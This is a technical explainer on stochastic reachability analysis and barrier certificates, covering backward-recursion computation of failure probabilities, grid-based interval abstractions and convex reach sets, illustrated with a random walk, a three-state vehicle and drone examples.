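# Stochastic reachability and barrier certificates: bounding the probability that a controlled system reaches an unsafe set

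## The system, the unsafe set and the probability to be bounded

Stochastic reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, computes or bounds the probability that a system under random disturbance enters a given set of states within a given time. If the set contains the states an engineer wants to avoid, such as a drone touching a wall or a reactor above its temperature limit, this is the probability of failure. Barrier certificates bound this probability more directly. A barrier certificate is a nonnegative function of the state that is at least 1 wherever the system has failed. A limit on how fast its expected value can grow gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

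Both techniques are used for verification and synthesis, which Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues distinguish in their survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. In verification, the controller already exists, and the analyst works out how likely it is to meet its specification. In synthesis, the analyst designs the controller, usually to make that probability as high as possible. The applications mentioned in the survey include air traffic, energy networks, biological systems and robotic manufacturing.

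### The system and its controller

Picture a drone that has to hold its place between two buildings in gusty wind. At regular instants, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the onboard computer reads the drone's position and velocity and sets the rotor speeds. Then the wind pushes. Position and velocity together make up the state x[k], the rotor command is the action u[k], and the gust is the disturbance v[k]. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, write every system of this kind as one equation:

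x[k+1] = F(x[k], u[k], v[k])

The dynamics function F takes the present state, the command and the gust, and returns the state one step later. F may be nonlinear, or even a neural network with noise added to its output. We assume that the actions come from a closed and bounded set, since rotors have a top speed, and that the disturbances at different steps are drawn independently from one distribution, which the analyst knows.

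Given the state and the action, only the gust is random. Each pair of state and action therefore determines a probability distribution over next states, which Laurenti and Lahijanian call the system's stochastic kernel.

The policy, written π, is the rule that picks the action; engineers also call it the controller. A policy may use the whole history of states and may randomize its choice of action. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. Once the policy is fixed, the drone's path is a random process, and we can assign probabilities to its possible paths.

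### Failure probability

The safe set X_s contains the states in which the drone must stay, here the positions and velocities that keep it clear of both buildings. All other states form the unsafe set X_u. The initial set X_0, a subset of X_s, contains the states from which the flight may begin. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the requirement applies.

For a start x_0 and a policy π, the failure probability is

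P( x[k] lies in X_u for at least one k from 0 to H, given x[0] = x_0 and π )

and the safety probability is one minus this number. A single entry counts as failure. A drone that clips a wall at step 3 and drifts back into the clear by step 4 has failed, whatever it does afterwards.

A guarantee has to cover every permitted start, so Laurenti and Lahijanian define the safety of the system as the infimum of the safety probability over X_0, which in practice means its value at the worst start. This is a stronger guarantee than an average over starts. In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues instead fix a tolerance ε and look for the probabilistic safe set, which contains all the starts from which the system is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For a drone operator, this set would be a map of the places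 where it is acceptable to take over from the pilot. *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* calls the same kind of threshold p-safety.

A controlled system usually has to reach a goal as well as stay safe. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the system reaches a target set, such as a landing pad, without first entering the unsafe set. A drone that hovers far from the pad for the entire time horizon can have a safety probability close to one and a reach-avoid probability of zero. In *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues study a version in which a rational adversary also influences the system, and the controller maximises the reach-avoid probability against the adversary's worst-case behaviour.

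### A random walk between two walls

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare methods on an example small enough to check by hand. The state is one number, there is no control, and each step adds noise:

x[k+1] = x[k] + v[k]

The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is the interval [-1, 1], the initial set is [-0.25, 0.25], and the horizon is H = 10. Many readers would take the paper's notation for the noise, N(0, 0.1), to mean a variance of 0.1, but the text gives 0.1 as the standard deviation. With a variance of 0.1, the walk would leave the safe set far more often.

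The true safety probability for this set-up is 0.9884, so the failure probability is 0.0116. Any sound method must return a lower bound on the safety probability of at most 0.9884, and the further the bound is below that figure, the more conservative the method is.

By symmetry, the worst starting points are the two ends of the initial set X_0. A walk starting at 0.25 is 0.75 from the nearer wall. Ten independent steps have a combined standard deviation of 0.1 times the square root of 10, or about 0.316, so the wall is about 2.37 standard deviations away and the chance that the walk is beyond it at step 10 is about 0.009. The failure probability is higher, at 0.0116, because some walks cross the wall earlier and come back. A forecast of the final state is therefore not enough to bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set. From the middle of the interval, the chance of ending outside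 is only about 0.0016, and a guarantee based on that start alone would not hold at the ends of X_0.

### Why not worst cases, averages or test flights

The older approach to safety verification is deterministic. Abate and colleagues describe reachability in this setting as a yes/no problem, in which either some trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set or none does. This works when disturbances have a known maximum, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. From any point in [-1, 1], a step larger than 2 in either direction leaves the interval, and the Gaussian distribution gives such a step a positive probability. Worst-case analysis therefore classifies the random walk as unsafe. It would do the same for a walk with a thousandth of the noise, and for a drone with the best possible controller if gusts of every size are possible.

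Cutting the noise off at some maximum makes a worst-case analysis possible, but the result can be far too conservative. In the random walk, for ten steps from 0.25 to be safe in the worst case, the cutoff can be at most 0.075, which is three quarters of one standard deviation. A single Gaussian step stays that small about 55 per cent of the time, and ten in a row do so about 0.2 per cent of the time. The truncated analysis would therefore show only about one run in four hundred to be safe, when nearly 99 in a hundred are. It ignores the fact that large steps are rare and that steps in opposite directions cancel.

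The horizon still matters when safety is probabilistic, though. Laurenti and Lahijanian observe that, over an infinite horizon, the safety probability is zero unless the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves. If there is such a region, the safety probability is the probability of reaching it without failing first. With additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, the safety probability is zero. In the random walk, for example, a single step from any safe state leaves the interval with at least some fixed probability p. The exit probability is smallest at the centre, where the step must exceed ten standard deviations, so p is around 10 to the power −23. The probability of surviving H steps is then at most (1 − p) to the power H, which tends to zero as H grows. The walk actually fails much sooner than this bound suggests, because small steps add up. A useful guarantee for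 such a system therefore always specifies a finite horizon, such as ten steps, one flight or one year of operation.

Averages also don't determine the probability of reaching the unsafe set. The mean position of the random walk stays at its starting point, inside the walls, yet the walk eventually leaves with probability one. Suppose an operator defines the cost of a flight as the number of steps it spends in the unsafe set, and averages this over a thousand flights. The average is 0.1 whether one drone leaves the corridor for a hundred steps or a hundred drones each leave for one step, but the share of flights that failed is 0.001 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Abate and colleagues use the indicator of the unsafe set, which equals 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The failure probability is the expected value of the maximum of this indicator along the path, whereas an ordinary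 cost is the expected value of a sum. Equivalently, the safety probability is the expected value of a product of indicators of the safe set, with one factor per step, so the product is zero if any step is unsafe.

A tester who releases the random walk from 0.25 a hundred times has about a 31 per cent chance (0.9884 to the power 100) of recording no failure. As a rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure support, at 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the failure probability is below roughly 3/n, and only for the start tested, not the rest of X_0. Lavaei and colleagues write that formal methods, being sound, do not need costly validation after the fact, which is right about the mathematics but probably too generous about the engineering. The proof covers every start in X_0 and all the randomness in v, but only for the F and the noise distribution that the analyst wrote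 down. If the real wind has heavier gusts than the Gaussian in the model, the theorem remains true but the drone may still hit the wall. Analysts therefore still need to test the model against the real world, even where they do not need to test the controller against the model.

### Supermartingales

The theory behind barrier certificates comes from the mathematics of gambling and relies on conditional expectation, the average of an uncertain quantity given what is already known. Before the next gust, the drone's computer has x[k] but not x[k+1]. For a function B of the state, the conditional expectation of B(x[k+1]) given x[k] is the average of B(x[k+1]) over all possible gusts, with the current state and the action held fixed.

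In general, "what one already knows" would include the entire past. If a process has the Markov property, the present state is enough, because it contains all the information in the past that bears on the future. Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which several rooms are heated with only one heater on at a time, and random disturbances affect each room's temperature. Because the disturbances at different times are independent, tomorrow's temperatures depend only on today's temperatures and the heater command. Disturbances in different rooms at the same moment may still be correlated. Real wind is not independent over time, since one strong gust makes another likely a second later. The usual solution is to add the wind speed to the state, so that only its unpredictable part remains in v, though this gives the state more dimensions.

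Now the gambler. Someone who repeatedly bets one pound on red at a roulette wheel with a single zero wins a pound with probability 18/37 and loses one with probability 19/37. Given the money in hand now, the expected amount after the next spin is lower by 1/37 of a pound. Changing the stake, or doubling it after each loss, does not reverse the sign. The gambler's wealth is a supermartingale: a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. In symbols, M[0], M[1], M[2] and so on form a supermartingale if

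E( M[k+1] given M[0], ..., M[k] ) ≤ M[k] at every step k.

If equality holds throughout, as with bets on a fair coin, the quantity is a martingale. The definition restricts only the average, so wealth may still rise on any particular spin, or on several in a row. But a gambler who plays such a game and cannot go into debt is unlikely ever to become rich. A barrier certificate applies the same reasoning to a measure of danger instead of wealth.

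The random walk is a martingale because its noise has mean zero. Its square is a natural gauge of how close the walk has come to either wall, but it is not a supermartingale, because the expected value of x[k+1] squared, given x[k], is x[k] squared plus 0.01, the variance of one step. This upward drift is typical of systems with persistent noise, so the finite-horizon versions of the theory allow a limited expected rise per step.

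### Origins

Harold Kushner, an applied mathematician at Brown University, brought the supermartingale idea into control theory in the 1960s through his work on stochastic stability. Laurenti and Lahijanian cite his 1967 report as the root of the approach. Engineers were already proving stability with Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like functions of the state that decrease along every trajectory. Under random disturbances, no useful function always decreases. Kushner required only that the function decrease on average, which makes it a supermartingale along the system's path.

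Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas extended this to safety. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) gave a method for continuous-time stochastic systems, including hybrid ones, whose state combines continuous quantities with discrete modes such as "heater on". The method returns an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. For polynomial systems, convex optimisation finds both the bound and the certificate that proves it. In *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), they presented this method alongside the deterministic version, where a certificate rules out every unsafe trajectory. In the worst-case setting, they stressed the practical advantage of not having to compute the set of reachable states.

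The recursive approach to reachability developed in the same years. In *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Amin, Abate and colleagues recast safety verification as an optimal control problem, and Abate and colleagues developed the idea fully in 2008. They worked in discrete time partly to avoid the technical questions of measurability that arise in continuous time. They obtained the exact failure probability, and the policy that minimises it, from a recursion that runs backwards from the final step. Researchers long treated this work and barrier certificates as separate subjects. Laurenti and Lahijanian derive both the certificates and the finite grids used to approximate the recursion on a computer as ways of overestimating the quantity that the recursion defines.

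## Computing the failure probability exactly by backward recursion

Dynamic programming computes the failure probability by starting at the final step, H, and working backwards. At step H nothing random remains, so the system has either failed or survived. One step earlier, the failure probability is an average over a single disturbance, and each further step back requires one more average of the same kind. This avoids adding up the probabilities of all the paths that enter the unsafe set, which are far too numerous even over a short horizon.

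### The recursion

For a fixed policy π, let V_k(x) be the probability that the system is in X_u at some step from k to H, given that x[k] = x. At the final step, V_H(x) is 1 if x is in X_u and 0 if it is in X_s.

Now take an earlier step k. If x lies in X_u, the system has already failed and V_k(x) = 1. If x lies in X_s, any failure must come at step k+1 or later, and its probability depends on where the next disturbance takes the system. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive the next line from the Markov property: a system that has moved to x' fails from then on with probability V_{k+1}(x'), wherever it came from. Averaging over x' gives, for x in X_s,

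V_k(x) = E( V_{k+1}(x[k+1]) given x[k] = x and u[k] = π_k(x) ).

To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, replace the policy's action with the action that makes the average smallest:

V_k(x) = min over actions a of E( V_{k+1}(x[k+1]) given x[k] = x and u[k] = a ).

After H rounds this gives V_0(x_0), the least failure probability that any policy can achieve from x_0.

The random walk between two walls has no actions, so each round of the recursion only takes an average. V_10 is 0 inside the interval [-1, 1] and 1 outside. V_9(x) is the probability that one Gaussian step leaves the interval, which is about 0.5 at the wall itself, 0.16 at 0.9, 0.001 at 0.7 and practically zero at 0.25. Each further round raises the failure probability farther from the walls, and after ten rounds V_0(0.25) is 0.0116.

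Abate and colleagues also give a recursion for the safety probability. It starts from 1 on the safe set, sets the value to 0 on the unsafe set at every step, and maximises where the failure recursion minimises. The two values add up to one at every state and step, so an analyst can compute whichever is more convenient. The safe set may also change with time, and round k then uses the safe set for step k. For example, an engineer who wants a room to warm up and then stay near 20 degrees can describe this as a safety problem in which the permitted temperature range narrows over time.

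### Why no policy can do better

The proof that V_0 is the minimum failure probability also works by backward induction. At step H there is no action left to choose, so every policy has the same failure probability, V_H. Suppose that from step k+1 onwards no policy can have a failure probability below V_{k+1}. Whichever action a policy takes in state x at step k, the system moves to some x' and then fails with probability at least V_{k+1}(x'). The policy's failure probability is therefore at least the average of V_{k+1} under that action, and V_k(x) is the minimum of this average over all actions. A policy that always takes the minimising action achieves equality.

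This argument covers all policies, including those that use the whole history of the flight or choose actions at random. Using the history does not lower the minimum failure probability, because the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Randomizing does not lower it either, because an average of several numbers is never below the smallest of them. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that deterministic Markov policies, which choose each action from the state and step number alone, are sufficient. A single such policy is optimal from every initial state, so it also gives the best possible guarantee for the worst initial state in X_0.

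The argument assumes that some action attains the minimum. Abate and colleagues show that this holds when the number of actions is finite. Laurenti and Lahijanian show it for a closed and bounded action set by requiring the stochastic kernel to vary continuously with the state and action. Without such a condition, a best policy may not exist. For example, if the risk keeps falling as thrust approaches a limit that the motor never reaches, there is always a slightly safer policy. Even then, the proof by Abate and colleagues provides a Markov policy whose risk is within any chosen margin of the optimum.

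The result also holds when the noise distribution is only partly known. In *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017), an adversary who knows the history picks the distribution at each step from a permitted set. A deterministic Markov policy still maximises the worst-case safety probability.

### Three states by hand

Consider a vehicle with three states: Far from an obstacle, Near it, and Unsafe. From Far, the vehicle stays Far with probability 0.9 and moves to Near with probability 0.1, whatever the controller does. In Near, the controller has two actions:

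- "Brake" leads to Far with probability 0.2, Near with 0.75 and Unsafe with 0.05.
- "Steer" leads to Far with probability 0.92 and Unsafe with 0.08.

With no steps left, V is 0 at Near and Far. With one step left, braking at Near fails with probability 0.05 and steering with probability 0.08, so the controller should brake, and V at Near is 0.05. V at Far is still 0, because the vehicle cannot get from Far to Unsafe in one step.

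With two steps left, braking fails with probability 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0875, where the first term is the probability of failing immediately and the second is the probability of staying Near and failing at the last step. A vehicle that has reached Far with one step left is out of danger, so steering still fails with probability 0.08 and is now the better choice.

| Steps left | Failure probability at Far | At Near, if it brakes now | At Near, if it steers now | Best action |
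|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Brake |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0875 | 0.08 | Steer |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.111 | 0.0846 | Steer |

Steering remains the better action for every longer horizon. Braking postpones the danger, so it makes sense only near the end of the horizon. Over three steps from Near, always steering gives a failure probability of 0.0874, and always braking gives 0.1166. The optimal value is 0.0846, which requires a policy that depends on the time step.

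Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the failure probability of the worst possible controller. From Near with two steps left, the worst plan is to brake and then steer, which fails with probability 0.11. Any controller, even a broken one, therefore fails with probability between 0.08 and 0.11 over those two steps. If 0.11 is acceptable, the analyst need not verify the controller.

In practice, the best policy often depends only slightly on time. Abate and colleagues computed it for a two-room version of their heating problem, with an outside temperature of 6 degrees, a permitted range of 17.5 to 22 degrees, and a horizon of 60 ten-minute steps. A command to switch heaters worked with probability 0.8, did nothing with probability 0.1, and put the system in the wrong mode with probability 0.1. For each pair of room temperatures, the best action barely changed until the last few steps.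 Using the policy for step 0 at every step would therefore be nearly optimal, and a thermostat could store one table instead of sixty.

### Reaching a target

Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the method to the reach-avoid problem. Let G be the target set, which lies inside X_s, and let R_k(x) be the greatest probability of reaching G by step H without first entering X_u. At the final step, R_H is 1 on G and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps R_k is 1 on G and 0 on X_u, and at the remaining states

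R_k(x) = max over actions a of E( R_{k+1}(x[k+1]) given x[k] = x and u[k] = a ).

Because the values on G and X_u are fixed, nothing that happens after the first visit to either set affects the computed probability. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) achieves the same effect by freezing the system as soon as it enters the target or leaves the safe set. The reach-avoid probability is then the probability that the frozen system is in the target at step H. *A stochastic reach-avoid problem with random obstacles* derives a similar recursion for an unsafe set that is random and varies with time.

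In the three-state example, let Far be the target. When the system is at Near with one step left, braking reaches the target with probability 0.2 and steering reaches it with probability 0.92, so the controller should steer. If safety were the only goal, it should brake.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) notes that when the recursion is too hard to compute, safety and reach-avoid problems need bounds in opposite directions. A safety guarantee requires an upper bound on the failure probability V_0, while a reach-avoid guarantee requires a lower bound on the success probability R_0. An approximation that errs upwards is therefore sound for safety, but for reach-avoid it would overstate R_0. A barrier certificate, for example, provides an upper bound on V_k.

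Bounding the probability of missing the target from above does not solve this problem if the bound is a single function of the state used at every step. At the final step, the probability of missing the target is 1 at every state outside G, including the starting state. The function must therefore be at least 1 at the starting state, which gives no information.

With an infinite horizon, the time left is always the same, so there is no reason to change the action with time. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) treats this case. One application is an investor who wants to reach a certain level of wealth before falling below a minimum. The paper assumes continuity conditions and that every Markov policy eventually brings the system either to the target or out of the safe set. Under these assumptions, a single function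 R satisfies the recursion with R on both sides, and a deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

### Continuous time

When the system moves continuously, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Take a one-dimensional state that follows

dx = f(x, u) dt + s(x, u) dW,

where f is the drift, the average speed under action u. The second term is the noise: W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk, and s sets its strength. Let v(t, x) be the least probability of entering X_u between time t and the final time T. Over a short interval dt, the discrete recursion requires v(t, x) to equal the smallest achievable average of v a moment later. Expanding that average for small dt gives, wherever v is smooth and x is safe,

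∂v/∂t + min over actions a of [ f(x, a) ∂v/∂x + ½ s(x, a)² ∂²v/∂x² ] = 0.

The term ∂v/∂t is the rate at which risk changes with time while the state stays fixed. It is never positive, because less time remains in which to fail. The term f ∂v/∂x is the speed of the drift multiplied by the slope of the risk, so it is positive when the drift carries the system towards danger. The last term is the effect of noise. A random push is equally likely to go either way, but where the risk curve bends upwards, a push towards the wall adds more risk than an equal push away from it removes. The minimum selects the action under which drift and noise together add the least risk. The equation means that, under this action, the average risk stays constant as the system moves. In several dimensions, the gradient of v replaces the slope, and the matrix of second derivatives of v replaces the curvature.

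To complete the problem, we set v to 1 on X_u at all times and to 0 at every safe state at the final time T. At time T, v therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set, so the ordinary theory of smooth solutions doesn't apply. Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros, in *On a Problem of Stochastic Reach-Avoid Set Characterization*, handle the jump with a weak form of dynamic programming that allows discontinuous payoffs. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) treats one variant in which the system must hit the target at some time before T and another in which it must be in the target at time T.

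For a continuous version of the random walk, with the same variance of 0.01 per unit of time, the equation reduces to ∂v/∂t + 0.005 ∂²v/∂x² = 0, which is the heat equation run backwards in time. Starting from 0.25 with ten units of time left, the failure probability is about 0.018, compared with 0.0116 for the discrete walk. The difference comes from paths that cross a wall and return between two steps. A guarantee in discrete time doesn't cover such crossings, so a drone operator has to choose a time step short enough to make them negligible.

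### When the controller cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the controller knows the state exactly, but real sensors are noisy, and some parts of the state may have no sensor. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, warn that wrongly assuming perfect knowledge may lead to overestimating the safety probability.

The error comes from the minimum in the recursion, which picks the best action separately for each state. For example, suppose a drone in fog is close to one of two buildings, with equal probability, and cannot detect which. Moving away from the nearby building fails with probability 0.01, and moving towards it fails with probability 0.5. The recursion for a known state gives a failure probability of 0.01, since the controller would always move away. In the fog, either direction is wrong half the time,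 so every policy has a failure probability of 0.255. In general, choosing one action for all the possible states can never do better on average than choosing the best action for each state.

Control theory usually handles an unknown state by replacing it with a belief, the probability distribution of the present state given all the observations and actions so far. The recursion then runs over beliefs instead of states. When the objective is a sum over time, this belief contains all the information the controller needs, but Lesser and Oishi show that it is not enough for safety. Suppose the fog may have hidden an earlier collision. If the drone is now near the left building, it must have hit something on the way, but if it is near the right building, it has been safe throughout. The controller should act as though the drone were on the right, because on the left the flight has already failed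 and no action can change that. The belief therefore has to cover both the present state and whether the system has stayed safe so far. A controller with perfect sensors doesn't need this record, because it would have detected the failure.

The amount of computation grows steeply with the number of steps. In *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Lesser and Oishi represent the best safety probability as the maximum over contingency plans, each of which fixes an action now and a further plan for every possible observation. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Many of these plans are never the best, but identifying them also takes a lot of computation. Lesser and Oishi therefore update the value only at a selected set of beliefs. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of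 Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) likewise gives a suboptimal policy and a lower bound on the best safety probability. In principle, leaving out plans still gives a valid lower bound, because the maximum over fewer plans cannot be higher.

### Why the exact recursion stops at finite systems

For a finite system, the recursion can be written as a short computer program. Each round visits every state, tries every action and averages over the possible next states. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so each round would require uncountably many optimisations, as Laurenti and Lahijanian note. Computing the probability for only one starting state doesn't avoid this problem, because V_0 at that state depends on V_1 at every state the system can reach in one step.

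The recursion is hard to compute exactly even for the random walk, which involves no optimisation. V_9 can be read from a table of the normal distribution. V_8 averages V_9 over another Gaussian step, so it is a two-dimensional Gaussian probability, and V_0 is a ten-dimensional one. With nonlinear dynamics and a choice of actions, there is usually no formula, and a computer cannot store an arbitrary function of a continuous variable. Schmid and Lygeros rewrite the recursion as a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, but it has one unknown for every state and step and one constraint for every state, action and step, so it has infinitely many of both.

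Approximation is therefore unavoidable, but a property of the recursion that Chen and colleagues call monotonicity makes sound approximation possible. If one function is at least as large as another at every state, its average over the next state is at least as large too, and so is the minimum of those averages over actions. Replacing V_{k+1} with a simpler function that lies above it therefore gives a function that lies above V_k, and continuing the recursion gives an upper bound on V_0. The simplest choice is a function that is constant on each cell of a finite grid.

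## Bounding reachability with finite grids and convex sets

A computer can store a function that is constant on each cell of a grid as a list of numbers, one per cell. For the list to give a sound upper bound on the failure probability, each number must be at least as large as the highest failure probability in its cell. The finite Markov model used to compute these numbers is called a finite abstraction of the original system.

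### From cells to interval probabilities

We divide the safe set X_s into n cells, C_1 to C_n, and treat the whole unsafe set as one more cell, C_{n+1}. Let q_k(i) be an upper bound on the failure probability from every state in C_i at step k. At step H, q_H is 0 for the safe cells and 1 for the unsafe one.

Take a fixed policy first. From a state x in C_i, the system moves to C_j with some probability T_j(x), and from there it fails with probability at most q_{k+1}(j). A bound that covers the whole cell is therefore

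q_k(i) = max over x in C_i of the sum over j of T_j(x) q_{k+1}(j).

With nonlinear dynamics, this maximum can be hard to find because the sum may have several peaks inside the cell and its weights change at every step. Laurenti and Lahijanian therefore relax the problem. For each pair of cells, they compute an interval from the lowest to the highest probability of moving from C_i to C_j over all points in C_i. They then maximize the sum over all numbers t_1 to t_{n+1} that lie within these intervals and add up to one. Every point in the cell corresponds to one permitted choice of these numbers, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original, and the bound stays sound.

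If the controller has a choice of actions, the intervals depend on the action as well. The model is then an interval Markov decision process, with the recursion

q_k(i) = min over actions a of the max over permitted t of the sum over j of t_j q_{k+1}(j).

The controller chooses one action for the whole cell before the adversary chooses t. The resulting policy is a table listing an action for every cell and step. If there are finitely many actions, the computer tries each one. If the actions form a continuous range, convex optimisation works when the transition probabilities are convex or concave in the action, but Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the general case as an open problem. An analyst can always try a finite sample of the actions instead. The bound is still sound, though the search may miss the best policy.

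The guarantee also depends on correct intervals. If a numerical search misses the highest probability of entering the unsafe set from some cell, the final bound may be too low.

### One row of the interval matrix

Divide the safe interval of the random walk into 20 cells of width 0.1. The row for the cell [0.8, 0.9] comes from a table of the normal distribution:

| Destination | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Adversary's choice |
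|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| [0.9, 1.0] | 0.136 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| [0.8, 0.9] | 0.341 | 0.383 | 0.341 |
| [0.7, 0.8] | 0.136 | 0.341 | 0.136 |
| [0.6, 0.7] | 0.021 | 0.136 | 0.021 |
| [0.5, 0.6] | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

The other cells have negligible probabilities. The walk is most likely to stay in its own cell when it starts from the centre, with probability 0.85. All the other extremes in the table occur at the two ends of the cell.

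The adversary's problem is a linear program, but sorting solves it without a general-purpose solver, as Givan, Leach and Dean showed in 2000. The adversary ranks the destinations from most to least dangerous, as in the table, and gives each one its lowest probability. These add up to 0.659, leaving 0.341 to distribute. Adding 0.136 to the unsafe set brings it to its highest allowed probability, and adding the remaining 0.205 to [0.9, 1.0] does the same for that interval. No other choice gives a larger sum, because it would have to move probability from a more dangerous destination to a less dangerous one.

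With two steps left, the bound for this cell is 0.387, while the true failure probability at its worst point, 0.9, is 0.290. The adversary chooses exactly the distribution of a walk that starts at 0.9, so the excess comes from the values of the destination cells. A walk that lands anywhere in [0.9, 1.0] counts as though it had landed on the wall. In effect, this shifts the walk outwards by about half a cell per step. With cells of width 0.1, the shift adds up to about 0.5 over ten steps, which is a serious distortion when the wall is only 0.75 away. Refining the grid to cells of width 0.02 reduces the total shift to about 0.1, and Laurenti and Lahijanian's guaranteed safety probability accordingly rises from about 0.75 to 0.975.

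Near the centre of the interval, the adversary also gains from the relaxation itself, because there are unsafe states on both sides. For the cell [0, 0.1], it can combine the rightward probabilities of a walk at 0.1 with the leftward probabilities of a walk at 0. The combined probability of landing more than 0.2 from the centre is 0.181, whereas it is at most 0.160 from any single point in the cell. If the system has a known structure, further constraints on t can sometimes exclude such combinations.

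### Convergence as the cells shrink

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that q_0 converges uniformly to V_0, the failure probability under the best policy, as the cells of a uniform grid shrink. A single sufficiently fine grid therefore brings the error below a chosen tolerance at every starting state, which makes the method complete up to a small margin as well as sound. The true failure probability of the policy it produces lies between V_0 and q_0, so it also converges uniformly to V_0.

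The theorem assumes that X_s is a bounded box, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that the probability of moving into any given set changes at a limited rate as the state and action change. The last condition excludes some ordinary models. Suppose a drone's next position follows exactly from its present position and velocity, and the wind disturbs only the velocity. A tiny shift in position can then change the probability of landing in a given set from 0 to 1. The interval model still gives a sound bound for this drone, but a finer grid is not guaranteed to bring the bound close to the true probability.

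The proof also yields an error estimate, which Laurenti and Lahijanian call conservative. They recommend running a second recursion for the chosen policy, with the adversary minimising the risk. This gives a lower bound on the policy's failure probability, and the gap between the two bounds shows how much could still be gained from a finer grid.

### Grids with one representative point per cell

A simpler method avoids searching each cell for extremes by picking one point in it, usually the centre, and using that point's transition probabilities for the whole cell. Schmid and Lygeros apply this to a robot that turns on the spot and then drives three metres, with a random error in its heading. They divide a room 50 metres square into one-metre blocks and estimate the transition probabilities for each block and each of 18 headings from 1,000 simulated moves. The resulting map is a useful estimate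 of where the robot is likely to reach its target, but it isn't a guarantee, because the error from the blocks and the simulation isn't bounded.

A guarantee requires a separate bound on the error, and this bound generally grows linearly with the horizon. Replacing a state by its representative point changes the expected value of the next step by at most e. Averaging does not enlarge the errors from later steps, so the total error after H steps is at most H times e. For the random walk with cells of width 0.02, e is about 0.04, and the error bound over ten steps is 0.40. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would require about 4,000 cells.

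The actual error is probably much smaller, because the formula adds the largest one-step error at every step, even when the walk is far from both walls. An interval model calculates the effect cell by cell, and Laurenti and Lahijanian report that its bounds are often tighter.

### Convex sets for linear systems

For linear systems it is possible to do without the grid. Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, consider a system of the form

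x[k+1] = A_k x[k] + B_k u[k] + w[k],

where A_k and B_k are known matrices and w[k] is the noise. A target tube is a sequence of safe sets, one for each time step. If the last one is a landing pad, the drone must also be on the pad at the final step.

Their main theorem concerns the set of starting states from which some policy keeps the system in the tube with probability at least α. This set is convex if the sets in the tube are convex; the set of actions is convex, closed and bounded; the noise has a log-concave density; and a mild continuity or closedness condition holds. A function is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, which is true of Gaussian, uniform and exponential densities.

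The proof follows the recursion backwards from the final step, where the safety probability is the indicator of a convex set. This indicator is log-concave if the logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity. Each earlier step substitutes a linear expression for the next state, multiplies by the noise density, integrates over the noise and maximises over the actions. All these operations preserve log-concavity, and the states at which a log-concave function is at least α form a convex set.

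The random walk meets the conditions. Its safety probability is 0.9884 at −0.25 and at 0.25, so it is at least 0.9884 everywhere in between, and these two calculations are enough to bound it for every starting point in X_0.

In higher dimensions, Vinod and Oishi build a polytope, a shape with flat faces, inside the convex set. They find a starting state that meets the threshold α, search outwards from it along a list of directions until the probability falls to α, and take the convex hull of the end points. The output is the polytope and a sequence of commands for each corner. If the computation stops early, the polytope is smaller but still valid. A weighted combination of the sets for two thresholds gives an inner approximation of the set for any threshold in between. For example, combining the sets for 0.6 and 0.9 with weights of 14 and 86 per cent gives a set that lies inside the set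 for 0.85.

The bound is conservative for two main reasons. First, the commands are all chosen at the start, so the controller cannot react to gusts. Second, the fast version of the algorithm relies on Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the random walk from 0.25, the probabilities of being outside the walls at each of the ten steps add up to 0.023, about twice the true failure probability, because a walk that is outside at step 9 is often still outside at step 10 and is counted both times. The guaranteed safety probability of 0.977 is still slightly better than the 100-cell grid achieves.

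The loss can be larger over long horizons. In a five-step spacecraft docking problem, Vinod and Oishi's bounds were on average 0.009 to 0.017 below the probabilities estimated by simulation. For a vehicle following a curved path over 50 steps, the average gap was 0.133. The simulations used the same fixed commands, so these figures exclude any gain from reacting to the noise.

The theorem applies only if the dynamics are linear and the safe set is convex. It does not cover a drone that has to fly around a building, because the straight line between two safe positions may pass through the building.

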